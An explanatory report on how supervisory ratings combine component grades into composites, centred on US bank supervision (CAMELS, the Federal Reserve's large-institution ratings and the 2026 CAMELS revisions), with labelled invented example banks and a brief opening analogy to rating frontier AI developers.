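# Single composite scores and separate component grades in supervisory ratings, from banks to AI developers

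## What a supervisory rating is and how its form can vary

A supervisory rating is a grade that a public supervisor gives to a firm it oversees. It summarizes what a long inspection found about how sound the firm is and how well it obeys the law. Bergin and Stiroh (2021) report in *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* that by 1926 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was already sorting the 900 banks it supervised on a simple scale. Supervisors have since built several rating systems. Some end in one grade for the whole firm, while others give only separate grades for parts of it, such as its capital or its management.

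The choice between those forms also arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their models could do damage far beyond the company, and outsiders see little of the security, testing and internal controls that affect that risk. A government deciding what such a company may release, or a customer deciding whether to rely on it, could use an informed judgment short enough to act on.

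### Who examines US banks, and what comes out of it

Several agencies supervise banks in the United States, and a bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, largely determines who examines it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and examines national banks. State agencies charter most other banks and share the work of examining them with a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve for state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, for those that have not. Credit unions have their own federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve also supervises holding companies, the parent companies that own most banks, so a banking group can have one rating for its bank and another for its parent.

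These agencies agree on common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Congress created it in 1978, after a series of bank failures and complaints that regulators used different tests to decide which banks needed special attention. The firms they supervise vary greatly in size. According to its *Supervisory Developments*, the Federal Reserve supervised 3,316 community banking organisations with combined assets of $3.1 trillion at the end of 2025, and eight very large firms with combined assets of $16.7 trillion.

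Examiners have access to a bank's files, models and staff that no outside analyst has. At a large bank they may review individual loans, question the assumptions behind a liquidity stress test, check the filters meant to catch money laundering, and judge whether the managers are competent. Compliance with the rules does not determine the outcome on its own because, as Bergin and Stiroh point out, a bank can comply with the letter of every statute and regulation and still behave unsafely.

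The examiners' report lists what the bank must fix. As of 2026, the Federal Reserve calls a lesser shortcoming an "observation". It calls a deficiency that threatens the bank's soundness or breaks the law a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is more serious and the bank must fix it first. Supervisors base the ratings on these findings and on what they learn between examinations. A serious enough fault can lower a rating or lead to an enforcement action, such as an order to stop a practice. Banks in satisfactory condition generally get new ratings every 12 to 18 months, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced a September rule that lets more small banks go 18 months between examinations. Supervisors monitor large institutions continuously and rate them based on several examinations a year.

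### Why the public does not see them

The agency tells a bank's directors and senior managers its ratings but does not publish them. Ratings are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the agency, and the bank generally may not share them without the agency's permission. Bergin and Stiroh explain this confidentiality by noting that examiners can see everything and have to make subjective judgments about what they see. Examiners' files contain the bank's strategy and trading positions, which competitors would like to read. Disclosure can also make a problem worse, since depositors who hear of a funding weakness may withdraw their money. In 1992, a federal appeals court gave another reason, holding that supervision works through an informal exchange of comment and response and succeeds only if the bank and regulator communicate well.

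Secrecy has drawbacks for both banks and outsiders. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public, although another appeals court found in 2017 that a bank had a concrete enough stake to sue because its rating affected its insurance premium. Outsiders may see the effects of a rating, such as a bank no longer expanding, with nothing on the public record to explain them.

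Ratings can also be either confidential or public. Congress required ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act, which grade how well a bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, to be public because it wanted publicity to put pressure on banks. The Federal Reserve publishes only totals for ratings of soundness, without naming firms.

### What supervisors use ratings for

Ratings began as a way to direct scarce examiners to troubled banks. John Heimann, who chaired the FFIEC while it developed the first uniform system, said the system's "primary purpose" was to help identify institutions that needed special supervisory attention. Supervisors still use ratings this way. Small banks with good ratings go longer between examinations, and banks with poor ratings may get extra examinations focused on their weak areas.

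One purpose of a rating is to tell the firm where it stands. Bergin and Stiroh compared the official documents that introduced each system and found no mention of this aim before 2004. The early documents mentioned informing Congress and the public, which makes sense only for totals across the industry, since each firm's grade is confidential. At a large bank, where findings can cover dozens of activities, a grade lets the directors see quickly how worried the supervisor is.

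The use of ratings that has grown most is deciding what a firm may do. Congress tied legal consequences to ratings in statutes of 1991, 1994, 1996, 1999 and 2010. Good ratings help a banking group to count as "well managed", a legal status that lets it expand with fewer approvals. Poor ones raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and, at the bottom of the scale, restrict severance payments to its executives. There is some evidence that ratings also affect lending. The FFIEC (2026), in a proposal published in May, cites a 2017 study by Kupiec, Lee and Rosenfeld in which downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth. The study tried to control for other causes, but a downgraded bank usually has troubles that would slow its lending anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the rating itself.

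Bergin and Stiroh distinguish two ways such consequences can work. A restriction may contain the problem itself, as when a bank that treats its customers badly is barred from opening new branches. Or it may penalize the firm so that managers hurry to fix whatever brought it on. For example, a holding company that loses its well-managed status faces limits on a wide range of expansion, including ventures unrelated to its weakness. A supervisor needs separate grades for separate areas to contain a particular problem, but can impose a general penalty knowing only whether the firm as a whole has passed.

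### Component, composite and profile

US agencies rate banks under CAMELS, a system named after the initials of the six areas it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An invented bank, Alder Creek, gets a 3 for management, a 1 for earnings and a 2 for each of the other four areas. Each of these grades is a component rating, and the full set, in CAMELS order, is the bank's profile, 2-2-3-1-2-2. Examiners also give the whole bank a single grade, its composite rating, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) calls "an overall appraisal" of the six areas.

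A bank's profile of component grades does not determine its composite. Alder Creek's components average 2, but under the CAMELS text that the Federal Reserve (1996) adopted, the composite is not an arithmetic average, and the definitions allow either a 2 or a 3 here. The profile also cannot be worked out from the composite. A neighbouring bank with a 2 in every area might also receive a composite of 2, although its examiners found little wrong with its management.

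### Three choices that are easy to run together

Rating systems differ in whether they have a composite, whether they express grades as numbers or words, and whether the components are combined by judgment or by formula. CAMELS has a numerical composite, and examiners use their judgment to combine its components, which are also graded in numbers. The Federal Reserve's large financial institution (LFI) rating system has no composite. Its grades are expressed in words, from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2", and a fixed rule uses them to determine whether the firm is well managed.

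The two systems therefore differ on all three points, but these differences don't have to occur together. A system can use numbers without a composite, and dropping the composite doesn't have to leave more to judgment. If the two systems produced different results, comparing them would not be enough to tell which of the three differences was responsible.

The table gives one workable system for each combination and applies it to Alder Creek. For systems without a composite, the decision is whether the bank may expand without asking permission. In the rows that use words, "strong" stands for 1, "satisfactory" for 2 and "less than satisfactory" for 3.

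| Composite? | Grades | Combined by | One possible system | Result for Alder Creek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Numbers | Judgment | The examiner weighs the six components and chooses a number, as in CAMELS | 2 or 3 |
| Yes | Numbers | Formula | The composite is the average of the components, rounded | 2 |
| Yes | Words | Judgment | The examiner chooses one word for the whole bank | "Satisfactory" or "less than satisfactory" |
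| Yes | Words | Formula | The composite is the same as the worst component | "Less than satisfactory" |
| No | Numbers | Judgment | An official reads the six numbers each time the bank wants to expand | Depends on the plan and the official |
| No | Numbers | Formula | The bank may expand freely if every component is 1 or 2 | Must ask permission |
| No | Words | Judgment | An official reads the six words and the examiners' reasons for them | Depends on the plan and the official |
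| No | Words | Formula | The bank may expand freely with at most one component below "satisfactory", a rule close to the LFI system's | May expand freely |

Alder Creek has the same components in every row, but it passes under some systems and fails under others, mostly because the systems combine the components differently. Changing numbers into words has little effect by itself, and CAMELS grades already have names, which Bergin and Stiroh list as strong, satisfactory, fair, marginal and unsatisfactory. Numbers do make grades easier to average, since "strong" and "fair" would first have to be turned into figures. Such averaging is doubtful because CAMELS is an ordinal scale. It ranks banks, but nothing in it establishes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

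The systems in the lower half of the table have no composite, but they still need a way to combine component grades. A decision about the whole firm, such as whether it may buy another bank, needs one answer, and somebody has to apply a rule to the six grades or weigh them to reach it. The choice between formula and judgment concerns only this last step. In both CAMELS and the LFI system, examiners set each component grade by judgment, and any rule only combines the grades they have set.

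### The dates

The FFIEC adopted the first uniform system, CAMEL, on 13 November 1979, with five components. In December 1996 it added sensitivity to market risk, the S in CAMELS, and put more emphasis on risk management; the Federal Reserve applied the new text from 1 January 1997. In 2004 the Federal Reserve introduced a new system for holding companies, RFI, which also has a composite and still covers US holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets. For larger ones, the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL* replaced RFI with three components and no composite, and these grades have been in use since 2019. The Federal Reserve then loosened the test for well-managed status, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes revisions to rating system for large banks* (2025) reported on 5 November 2025. Since 16 January 2026 a single "Deficient-1"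 no longer disqualifies a large institution. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) issued final revisions to CAMELS, which keep the composite and the six components but tie the grades more closely to risks that would materially affect a bank's financial condition. The council can only recommend the revisions, and each agency has to adopt them. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will keep applying the earlier text until it adopts one.

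## The CAMELS composite, one number set by examiner judgment

After grading a bank's six components, an examiner still has to choose one number for the whole bank. The FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), the formal name of CAMELS, provides a short definition of each composite grade and a few sentences on how the composite relates to the components. The table condenses the five definitions.

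| Composite | Condition of the bank | Worst component generally allowed | Weaknesses, and whether managers can fix them | Supervisors' response | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | 2 | Minor; managers handle them routinely | No cause for concern | Most able to withstand a downturn |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound | 3 | Moderate; managers are able and willing to correct them | Informal and limited | Stable |
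| 3 | Some supervisory concern | 4 | Moderate to severe; managers may lack the ability or will to correct them in time | More than normal supervision, perhaps enforcement action | Failure unlikely |
| 4 | Unsafe and unsound | None stated | Severe or worse; managers are not resolving them | Close attention, usually formal enforcement action | Failure a distinct possibility |
| 5 | Extremely unsafe and unsound | None stated | Beyond managers' ability or will to correct | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help at once | Failure highly probable |

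The definitions cover both the bank's condition and how likely its managers are to fix its problems. A bank with moderate weaknesses belongs in grade 2 if its directors can and will correct them, and may belong in grade 3 if they won't. Examiners also judge risk management relative to the bank's size and complexity, so a small lender with basic controls can earn a 1. The FFIEC left comparisons with similar banks out of the definitions because it did not want examiners to rely on statistics to justify a grade.

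Some people who commented on the draft in 1996 complained that so much of this was subjective. The council replied that judgment "cannot be eliminated" and that an examiner who knows the bank can apply it reasonably.

### How far the composite can depart from the components

The composite "generally bears a close relationship" to the component ratings, but examiners are not allowed to calculate it by averaging them. They weight the components differently depending on the bank. Market risk, for example, might count for a lot at a bank with a large trading business and for very little at one that takes deposits and lends to local shops. Examiners may also consider any other factor that bears significantly on the bank's soundness.

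The addition of a sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, in 1996 illustrates the effect of this flexibility. Under an averaging rule, the new component would have changed composites even at banks whose condition had not changed. A bank graded 2-2-3-3-3 on the five old components averages 2.6, which rounds to 3. Adding a 1 for sensitivity to market risk lowers the average to 2.33, which rounds to 2. The FFIEC expected no such shift, because examiners already considered market risk when they chose the composite. Trials of the new system in 185 examinations between July and October 1996 found few significant differences in ratings.

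The sixth grade added detail. A bank with weak earnings and poor liquidity might also be badly exposed to a rise in interest rates, and the five older grades would not have shown that exposure separately. At the same time, the council recommended that the agencies disclose component ratings to each bank's directors and senior managers, so that the people who had to act on the detail would see it.

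Although the examiner is free to choose the weights, the definitions limit the result. A composite of 1 generally requires every component to be 1 or 2. A composite of 2 generally allows no component worse than 3, and a composite of 3 none worse than 4. It follows that a bank whose worst component is a 3 can generally get no better than a 2 overall. If its worst component is a 4, the best composite is generally a 3, and if it is a 5, the best is a 4. Since higher numbers are worse, the rule for all of these cases is:

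composite ≥ worst component − 1

The composite is generally at most one grade better than the worst component. For example, a bank rated 4 for liquidity and 1 for everything else has an average of 1.5, but its composite should generally be no better than 3. This limit makes sense for banks because a bank that cannot pay its depositors tomorrow will close however good its loans are.

The limit constrains the composite much less for a bank that is mediocre throughout. A bank rated 3 on all six components has none worse than 3, so the limit alone would permit a composite of 2. An examiner would have to rule out the 2 based on the definition's wording, since it would be hard to call a bank "fundamentally sound" when every part of it is less than satisfactory. The word "generally" also makes the limit a strong presumption, which an examiner could depart from in an unusual case.

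No matching limit keeps the composite from being worse than every component. The training text *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, written for bank directors, gives the example of First State Bank, whose component ratings are 3-3-3-3-2-2. Examiners gave it a composite of 3 because poor oversight by its managers and board had let the loan portfolio deteriorate. Directors taking the course often answer 4, which is worse than any of the six components. The course does not reject that answer as impossible, but explains that the problems, though serious, appear to be fairly new and so are probably not yet severe enough for a 4.

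Supervisors can disagree about the composite too. In one appeal, the OCC changed a bank's composite from 5 to 4. The bank's condition was still serious, but the reviewers concluded that a 4 described it better as of the examination date. Under the definitions, failure is "highly probable" for a bank rated 5 and "a distinct possibility" for a bank rated 4.

### A bank that could get a 2 or a 3

Suppose Alder Creek, the invented bank from earlier, has a weaker year and its earnings grade slips from 1 to 2. Its profile is now 2-2-3-2-2-2, and management is its only component below satisfactory. The six grades average 2.17, so an averaging rule would give the bank a 2. Under the CAMELS definitions, the examiner may choose a 2 or a 3.

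A composite 2 would be reasonable if the bank's internal auditor had resigned and checks on its loan files had fallen six months behind, but the directors had hired a replacement and set a date for clearing the backlog. The need to improve audit practices would be enough for a 3 in management, but the weakness would be moderate and the directors would evidently be dealing with it.

Now suppose examiners had found the same backlog at the previous examination, and the directors had promised to clear it but had done nothing. The chief executive dominates the board and thinks audits are a waste of money. The bank has also started lending to property developers, a business none of its officers knows. Borrowers are still paying, so asset quality remains a 2. A composite of 3 would be reasonable because the managers seem to lack the will to fix a known problem, and perhaps the ability to run the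 new business.

Both versions of Alder Creek have the same six component grades. A 3 for management can mean that practices need improvement or that the managers' abilities may be insufficient for the kind of bank they run. A composite of 2 is consistent with the first weakness but hard to reconcile with the second, because it requires weaknesses that are "well within" the managers' capabilities to correct. A bank's directors would therefore learn something from a composite of 3 that they could not have worked out from the component grades, though they would need the examiners' written reasons to know exactly what it was.

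At composite 2, the supervisors' response is informal and limited, while at 3 it may include an enforcement action. Even with a composite of 2, a 3 for management can have legal consequences for Alder Creek. The FFIEC noted in its May 2026 proposal that both ratings are relevant to well-managed status.

### Why management counts for more

If Alder Creek's single 3 were for earnings, its average would still be 2.17, but it would probably have a better chance of a composite of 2. Under the 1996 text, examiners give only the management component "special consideration" when choosing the composite. The FFIEC reasoned that a bank's risk depends heavily on how its managers respond to changing business conditions or new activities. According to the training text for directors, management is "factored in very heavily" because weak oversight can affect every part of a bank. Asset quality also tends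 to get extra weight, since bad loans reduce earnings and may then force the bank to raise more capital.

Management also affects the composite in other ways. When examiners grade each of the other five components, they consider how well managers identify, measure, monitor and control risk. The composite definitions refer repeatedly to managers' ability and willingness to correct problems. Findings from specialist examinations, such as those of consumer compliance or information systems, also affect the composite largely through the management grade.

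Suppose examiners find that a bank has no workable plan for replacing deposits if large customers leave. They may lower its liquidity grade from 2 to 3, lower its management grade to 3 for failing to oversee liquidity, and then give the management grade extra weight in the composite. Bankers call this double counting, though in this example the same fault counts three times. In 1996 the FFIEC rejected the label and called the overlap a "balanced assessment" of how one factor can affect several components.

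Whether the second deduction is fair depends on what the examiners learned about the managers. If a treasury officer made one mistake that the directors would normally have caught, the liquidity grade already covers it. But if the directors never read the liquidity reports, they may well be neglecting the lending reports too, and a lower management grade adds new information. An examiner using judgment can allow for the overlap when choosing the composite, but the bank has little way of checking that the examiner did so.

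### What the agencies found in ratings from 2000 to 2025

Before proposing any changes, the agencies analysed the CAMELS ratings that banks received from 2000 to 2025. According to the FFIEC, composite and component ratings generally moved together, but how closely they did so varied considerably over time. The analysis suggested that the management component had influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years.

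This fits the banks' complaint, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The council published no coefficients or tables with the finding, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some influence is also to be expected, because examiners following the 1996 text had to give management special consideration, and the finding alone cannot show that they gave it too much.

Management's growing influence on the composite in recent years could be partly a statistical effect. In good years most banks have sound capital, healthy earnings and few bad loans, so their financial grades barely differ. If every bank got a 2 for the other five components and a third of them got a 3 for management, management would be the only component that could explain any difference between their composites, even if examiners gave it no more weight than before.

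Correlation also doesn't establish which grade came first. Under the 1996 text, examiners consider "the overall performance of the institution" when they grade management, so the management grade will tend to resemble the composite even if they never use one to set the other. A better test would compare banks whose only 3 is for management with banks whose only 3 is for another component, and count how often each group gets a composite of 3. If the special consideration given to management has a large effect, the first group should get a 3 clearly more often.

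Brendan Clegg, a lawyer who used to work at the OCC, has seen cases that support the agencies' finding. In *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* (Alix, 2026), he describes management ratings that received undue weight in the composite, and finds it difficult to imagine a bank with a management rating worse than its composite. If examiners usually behave this way, they would give Alder Creek a 3, and would seldom use the choice that the definitions leave open in the bank's favour.

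### The May 2026 proposal

The FFIEC's proposed revisions of May 2026 kept the composite, the six components and the 1-to-5 scale. They also kept the limits that tie the composite to the worst component, so it would still generally be at most one grade better than that component. The proposed text dropped the sentence ruling out an arithmetic average, but examiners could still weight some components more than others, which a plain average does not allow.

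The largest changes concerned management. The council proposed to delete the sentence on special consideration. It also proposed that examiners generally give a 3 or worse for weak risk management only where the weakness creates "material financial risk" to the bank. A bank could still receive a 3 for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard its assets or significant violations of law. The council would drop four factors from the management grade: depth of management and succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, willingness to serve the community, and the bank's overall performance.

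Other changes would reduce the overlap between grades. General references to managers' ability to control risk would disappear from the other five components, and more specific tests would replace them where appropriate. For example, examiners grading liquidity would look at contingency funding plans and cash flow forecasts. Specialist findings would count only if they affected the bank's financial condition, posed a material financial risk or reflected significant violations of law. Examiners who relied on an unlisted factor would have to document it and explain why.

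The council also rewrote the composite definitions, so the changes would affect a bank like Alder Creek more than deleting one sentence would. The new definitions drop the references to whether managers are able and willing to correct weaknesses, which separate a 2 from a 3 in the 1996 text. A bank would generally receive a 2 if its weaknesses do not result in material financial risk. It would receive a 3 if its financial performance is less than satisfactory, or if inadequate risk management results in material financial risk.

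Under these definitions, Alder Creek's backlog of audit work would probably not lower its management grade, so the bank would have a 2 in every component and a composite of 2. If its careless move into property lending were a material financial risk, management would get a 3, and the same finding would match the new definition of composite 3 almost word for word. Examiners would therefore give fewer 3s for management, but each one would be more likely to lower the composite too. They would exercise much of their judgment earlier, when deciding whether a risk is material, rather than when choosing the composite.

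Two questions in the proposal went further than its text. In Question 6, the council asked whether the framework should set an expectation of "no single component rating driving the composite rating", with additional justification where one does. The expectation would apply to every component, and it is hard to reconcile with the limits the council proposed to keep. The bank with 1-1-1-1-4-1 should generally get a composite no better than 3 because of its liquidity alone, so an examiner would have to write an additional justification for doing what the definitions normally require. The expectation would make more sense if it applied only where an examiner goes beyond the one-grade limit, such as by giving Alder Creek a 3 when the limit permits a 2.

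Question 7 was whether a less than satisfactory management grade should be rare, and require additional justification, when all the other components are satisfactory, which is exactly Alder Creek's situation. Such a rule would discourage examiners from penalizing untidy paperwork at a healthy bank, but it would also make them hesitate to give a low management grade in the one case where a separate grade adds information that the financial grades lack.

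### Banks and their critics on the management rating

The banks' complaint predates the proposal. Starling Insights' *Should We Redefine the "M" in CAMELS?* (2025) reports that in early 2025, Greg Baer and Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, argued that regulators relied disproportionately on the management component to set composites and impose sanctions. The institute has also petitioned the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to rewrite the system, arguing that ratings now have legal consequences they did not have when it began.

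The Bank Policy Institute's *Shifting Sands in Supervision* argues that a financially strong bank can get a poor management rating because it did not run its business the way its examiners wanted, a problem the paper calls "The Runaway 'M'". That rating then lowers the composite, which can raise the bank's insurance premium or stop a merger. On this view, a persistent gap between the management and financial grades is itself suspicious, because good management and good financial results should usually go together.

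Several officials accepted at least part of this. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and FFIEC chair, told Congress that ratings should not rest on "isolated or process-driven deficiencies", according to Starling Insights. FDIC chair Travis Hill also backed the proposal. Comptroller Jonathan Gould of the OCC supported its direction but thought it did too little about double counting in the management component, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in May.

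Banks asked for further changes when they commented in August. The American Bankers Association wanted more objective and predictable ratings, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). The Independent Community Bankers of America welcomed guardrails against "excessive subjectivity" (ICBA, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute went furthest, asking regulators to abolish the management component or replace it with one for material operational risks and internal controls. It also wants clearer standards for the composite.

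Critics reply that poor management shows before losses do. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that the other components lag behind trouble or at best coincide with it. Rossi, who teaches at the University of Maryland and once headed risk management for consumer lending at Citigroup, would add a separate component for risk management. For example, when a bank lowers its lending standards, its earnings rise for a year or two. Asset quality falls only when borrowers stop paying, and earnings and then capital fall after that. An examiner who looked at the lending decisions in the first year would have time to act.

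Some risks may not appear in the financial grades until it is too late. Mayra Rodríguez Valladares, a consultant quoted by Alix, cites cyberattacks and computer outages, and worries that examiners could no longer raise the lack of a successor at a small bank. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren warned that by the time a risk is large enough to count as material, depositors may have noticed it too. At Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, depositors withdrew tens of billions of dollars in a day. The senators agreed that supervisors had paid too much attention to box-ticking, but asked the council to add "risks that could develop into material financial risks" to the definitions.

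Letting supervisors judge managers also has a historical justification. An essay in the Yale law blog Notice & Comment, drawing on a history of bank supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, traces the growth of this discretion to the New Deal and federal deposit insurance. Before the 1930s, shareholders could lose more than they had invested when a bank failed, so they had a strong reason to watch its managers. Insured depositors have little reason to do so, and the insurer has to rely on examiners.

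The critics are right that financial results arrive late, but giving management more weight helps only if examiners can tell the management failings that lead to losses from those that lead only to poor paperwork. Otherwise, the extra weight makes the composite noisier without making it an earlier sign of trouble. The banks' argument is also incomplete, because good earnings are weak evidence of good management during a boom, when reckless lenders often report the best results.

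The deletion of special consideration and the new threshold for a 3 would also affect early warnings differently. Deleting special consideration would reduce the management rating's effect on the composite, but a bank with poor controls could still get a 3 for management, and its directors and examiners would still see it. Under the new threshold, the same bank might get a 2 for management, and the warning would disappear from the ratings. Someone who cared mainly about early detection could accept the first change and oppose the second. That would probably not satisfy the senators, who want poor risk management to have consequences for a bank, because many of those consequences depend on the composite.

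How much the threshold would hide depends on the meaning of "material financial risk". *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the council had left the term undefined. In explaining the new composite 4, the FFIEC treated material financial risk as an alternative to "observable deterioration of financial condition", so a risk could apparently be material before any loss appeared. If examiners read it that way, they could still mark down a bank like Alder Creek for entering a business it does not understand, but if they wait for bad loans, the critics' fear is justified. The council acknowledged that banks might neglect controls that no longer affected their ratings and could incur losses as a result, though it expected the costs to be modest.

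### The revisions of 4 December 2026

The final revisions kept management as one of the six components, despite the request to abolish it, and kept the emphasis on material risks. The FFIEC's announcement does not list the individual changes, so it does not show whether the council deleted special consideration, kept the proposed threshold for a 3 in management, or adopted the expectations raised in questions 6 and 7.

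The announcement also did not name any agency that had adopted the revisions. Newsroom America reported that the OCC promised only to consider them, and the agency's own proposal gives it an opportunity to return to double counting, where Gould had found the May draft too weak. If the OCC's version departed from the council's, examiners could judge a national bank and a state bank with the same weaknesses by different definitions. State supervisors have reason to dislike this. CSBS's *FFIEC Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (2026) valued CAMELS as a common baseline for federal and state examiners and supported the call for a "properly calibrated" management rating.

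## The Federal Reserve's grades for large institutions, without a composite

The Federal Reserve adopted the LFI system in November 2018, and it took effect on 1 February 2019. The system gives three grades in words and no composite.

The system covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and savings and loan holding companies of that size unless they are mainly insurers or commercial businesses. For the holding companies through which foreign banks own US subsidiaries, the threshold is $50 billion. The system covered 36 holding companies in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025), by Federal Reserve staff members Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues. The Federal Reserve proposed a $50 billion threshold for all of these companies in August 2017, but raised it for US companies after Congress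 exempted those with less than $100 billion from the stricter standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

### Three components

The grades for two of the components, for Capital Planning and Positions and for Liquidity Risk Management and Positions, each reflect both what the company has and how well it plans. For capital, examiners ask whether the company could absorb losses and keep lending through a range of conditions, including stressful ones, and whether it could tell from its own planning how much capital it needs. A company can meet every legal minimum and still get a low grade if examiners think its particular risks call for more. For liquidity, they ask the same two questions about its ability to pay what it owes on time.

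The third component, Governance and Controls, covers the directors, the managers of each line of business, the staff who monitor risk independently of those managers, internal audit, and compliance with the law, including consumer protection law. At the largest US companies it also covers recovery planning, which means having workable ways to recover from financial trouble without extraordinary government help.

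Asset quality and earnings have their own grades under CAMELS but not in this system. Examiners instead consider bad loans and weak profits when they set the three grades. The system has no management grade either, because each component covers a different part of what managers do. One fault can lower more than one grade, so the double counting that bankers complain about under CAMELS can happen here too.

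### Four grades

The table condenses the definitions that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2018, with supervisors' responses as they stand in 2026.

| Grade | Condition | What it would take to fix | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | Strong enough to operate safely through a range of conditions; remaining faults are unlikely to threaten that | Correction of individual issues | The company must correct the issues |
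| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Material weaknesses may put future safety at risk if the company does not resolve them in time | Work within the normal course of business | A timetable and close monitoring; a downgrade is likely if the company fails |
| Deficient-1 | No material threat to current condition, but future safety is at significant risk | Usually a material change to the business model, finances or practices | Timely correction; possible enforcement action; possible barrier to expansion |
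| Deficient-2 | Deficiencies threaten the company's safety now or have already made it unsafe | Comprehensive measures, starting immediately | Formal enforcement action very likely; approval to expand unlikely |

Until 16 January 2026, the Federal Reserve strongly presumed that a Deficient-1 grade would also lead to an enforcement action. That now depends on the circumstances.

Whether a firm receives the second or third grade depends largely on how much it must change to fix a problem. Suppose Marlow Financial, an invented holding company with $300 billion in assets, produces its liquidity reports several days late. If it can fix this by repairing a link between two computer systems, "Conditionally Meets Expectations" would be reasonable. If it has to redesign how every business line reports its funding needs, the same delay may justify a Deficient-1 because Marlow will probably be exposed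 for longer, even though it has the same amount of cash.

The definitions are nearly the same for each component, apart from the subject. They are so alike that the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL; Correction* (2019) had to fix two places where the text for liquidity and for governance still referred to capital planning. A Deficient-1 should therefore mean a similar degree of danger in any component.

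Strengths within a component do not necessarily make up for a weakness. Under the 2018 text, examiners can give a Deficient-1 for governance because of one significant deficiency in one important business line, even if the rest of that component meets expectations.

### The system it replaced

From 2004 the Federal Reserve had rated bank holding companies of all sizes under RFI/C(D). The letters stand for risk management, financial condition, the impact of the group's other businesses on its banks, the composite, and the depository institutions (the banks themselves). Each grade was a number from 1 to 5. Risk management and financial condition also had four subcomponent grades each, so a company could receive 13 grades, compared with three under the LFI system.

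Examiners set the RFI composite by weighing risk management, financial condition and impact according to their importance at each company. Capital and liquidity were subcomponents of financial condition, alongside asset quality and earnings. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors began to review capital and liquidity at the largest companies every year, often comparing several companies at once. Under RFI, their conclusions fed into a subgrade two levels below the composite. The Federal Reserve wanted a system that reported those conclusions directly.

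This was a good reason to make capital and liquidity full components, but not to abandon numbers or the composite, because the Federal Reserve could have put a 1-to-5 composite above the three new components.

### The case against a composite

The Federal Reserve left out a composite rating because, it argued, capital, liquidity, and governance and controls are each necessary to a company's strength, so a company is in satisfactory condition only if it is sound in all three. It also thought a composite was unlikely to add any information and "could dilute the clarity and impact of the component ratings".

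In the 16 comments on the proposal, several commenters disagreed, arguing that a composite would give a fuller view of a company's health. Several also wanted the decision on well-managed status to rest on an assessment of the whole company, and one wanted a composite to be the only basis for that decision.

Suppose Marlow has plenty of capital but no workable plan for replacing large deposits that customers can withdraw at once. Much of its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, may be tied up in loans that it cannot sell in a day. Marlow needs both capital and liquidity, so, as under CAMELS, an overall grade that let strong capital fully offset weak liquidity would be misleading.

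The argument is weaker for governance. If Marlow's only fault is that its credit card business handles complaints badly, it could pay fines for years and remain solvent. The Federal Reserve made a similar distinction in 2018, when it said that a company with a Deficient-1 for capital or liquidity was more likely to be declared in "troubled condition", a formal status with further restrictions, than one whose only Deficient-1 was for governance. Poor governance can destroy a company, but usually by first causing losses or frightening depositors, which leaves more time to act.

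If all three areas are necessary, that is a reason not to average their grades, but a composite could still be set equal to the worst component. The Federal Reserve has also moved away from treating all three as necessary. In the notice that loosened the test for well-managed status, the Federal Reserve (2025) judged that a company with one Deficient-1 and two better grades would generally be strong enough to operate safely, but it still left out the composite.

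The Federal Reserve grades large holding companies on three components with four possible grades each, which allows 4³ = 64 combinations. CAMELS grades banks on six components with five possible grades each, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625. A director can take in three grades at a glance, so a large holding company's directors need a composite less than a bank's directors do.

A composite could add information only if examiners set it by judgment, because anyone with the three grades could work out one calculated by a fixed rule. Suppose Marlow and a competitor, Tern Holdings, both receive "Conditionally Meets Expectations" for all three components. Marlow has three unrelated problems: an outdated capital model, slow liquidity reports and a vacancy in internal audit. All of Tern's problems come from one unreliable data system, and if it fails, Tern's managers will lose track of the company's capital,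 cash and risk limits at the same time. Tern is in more danger, and an examiner could show that by giving it a worse composite.

LFI examiners can also use the governance grade to show how problems in different areas interact. In the 2017 proposal, the Federal Reserve planned for supervisors to check whether a company's problems had a common cause or formed a pattern reflecting deeper weaknesses in governance. Such a pattern could justify a downgrade. If examiners lowered Tern's governance grade to Deficient-1, the two profiles would differ and a composite would add little. The Federal Reserve's claim is therefore reasonable as long as examiners use the governance grade this way, which is part of what they use a composite for in other systems.

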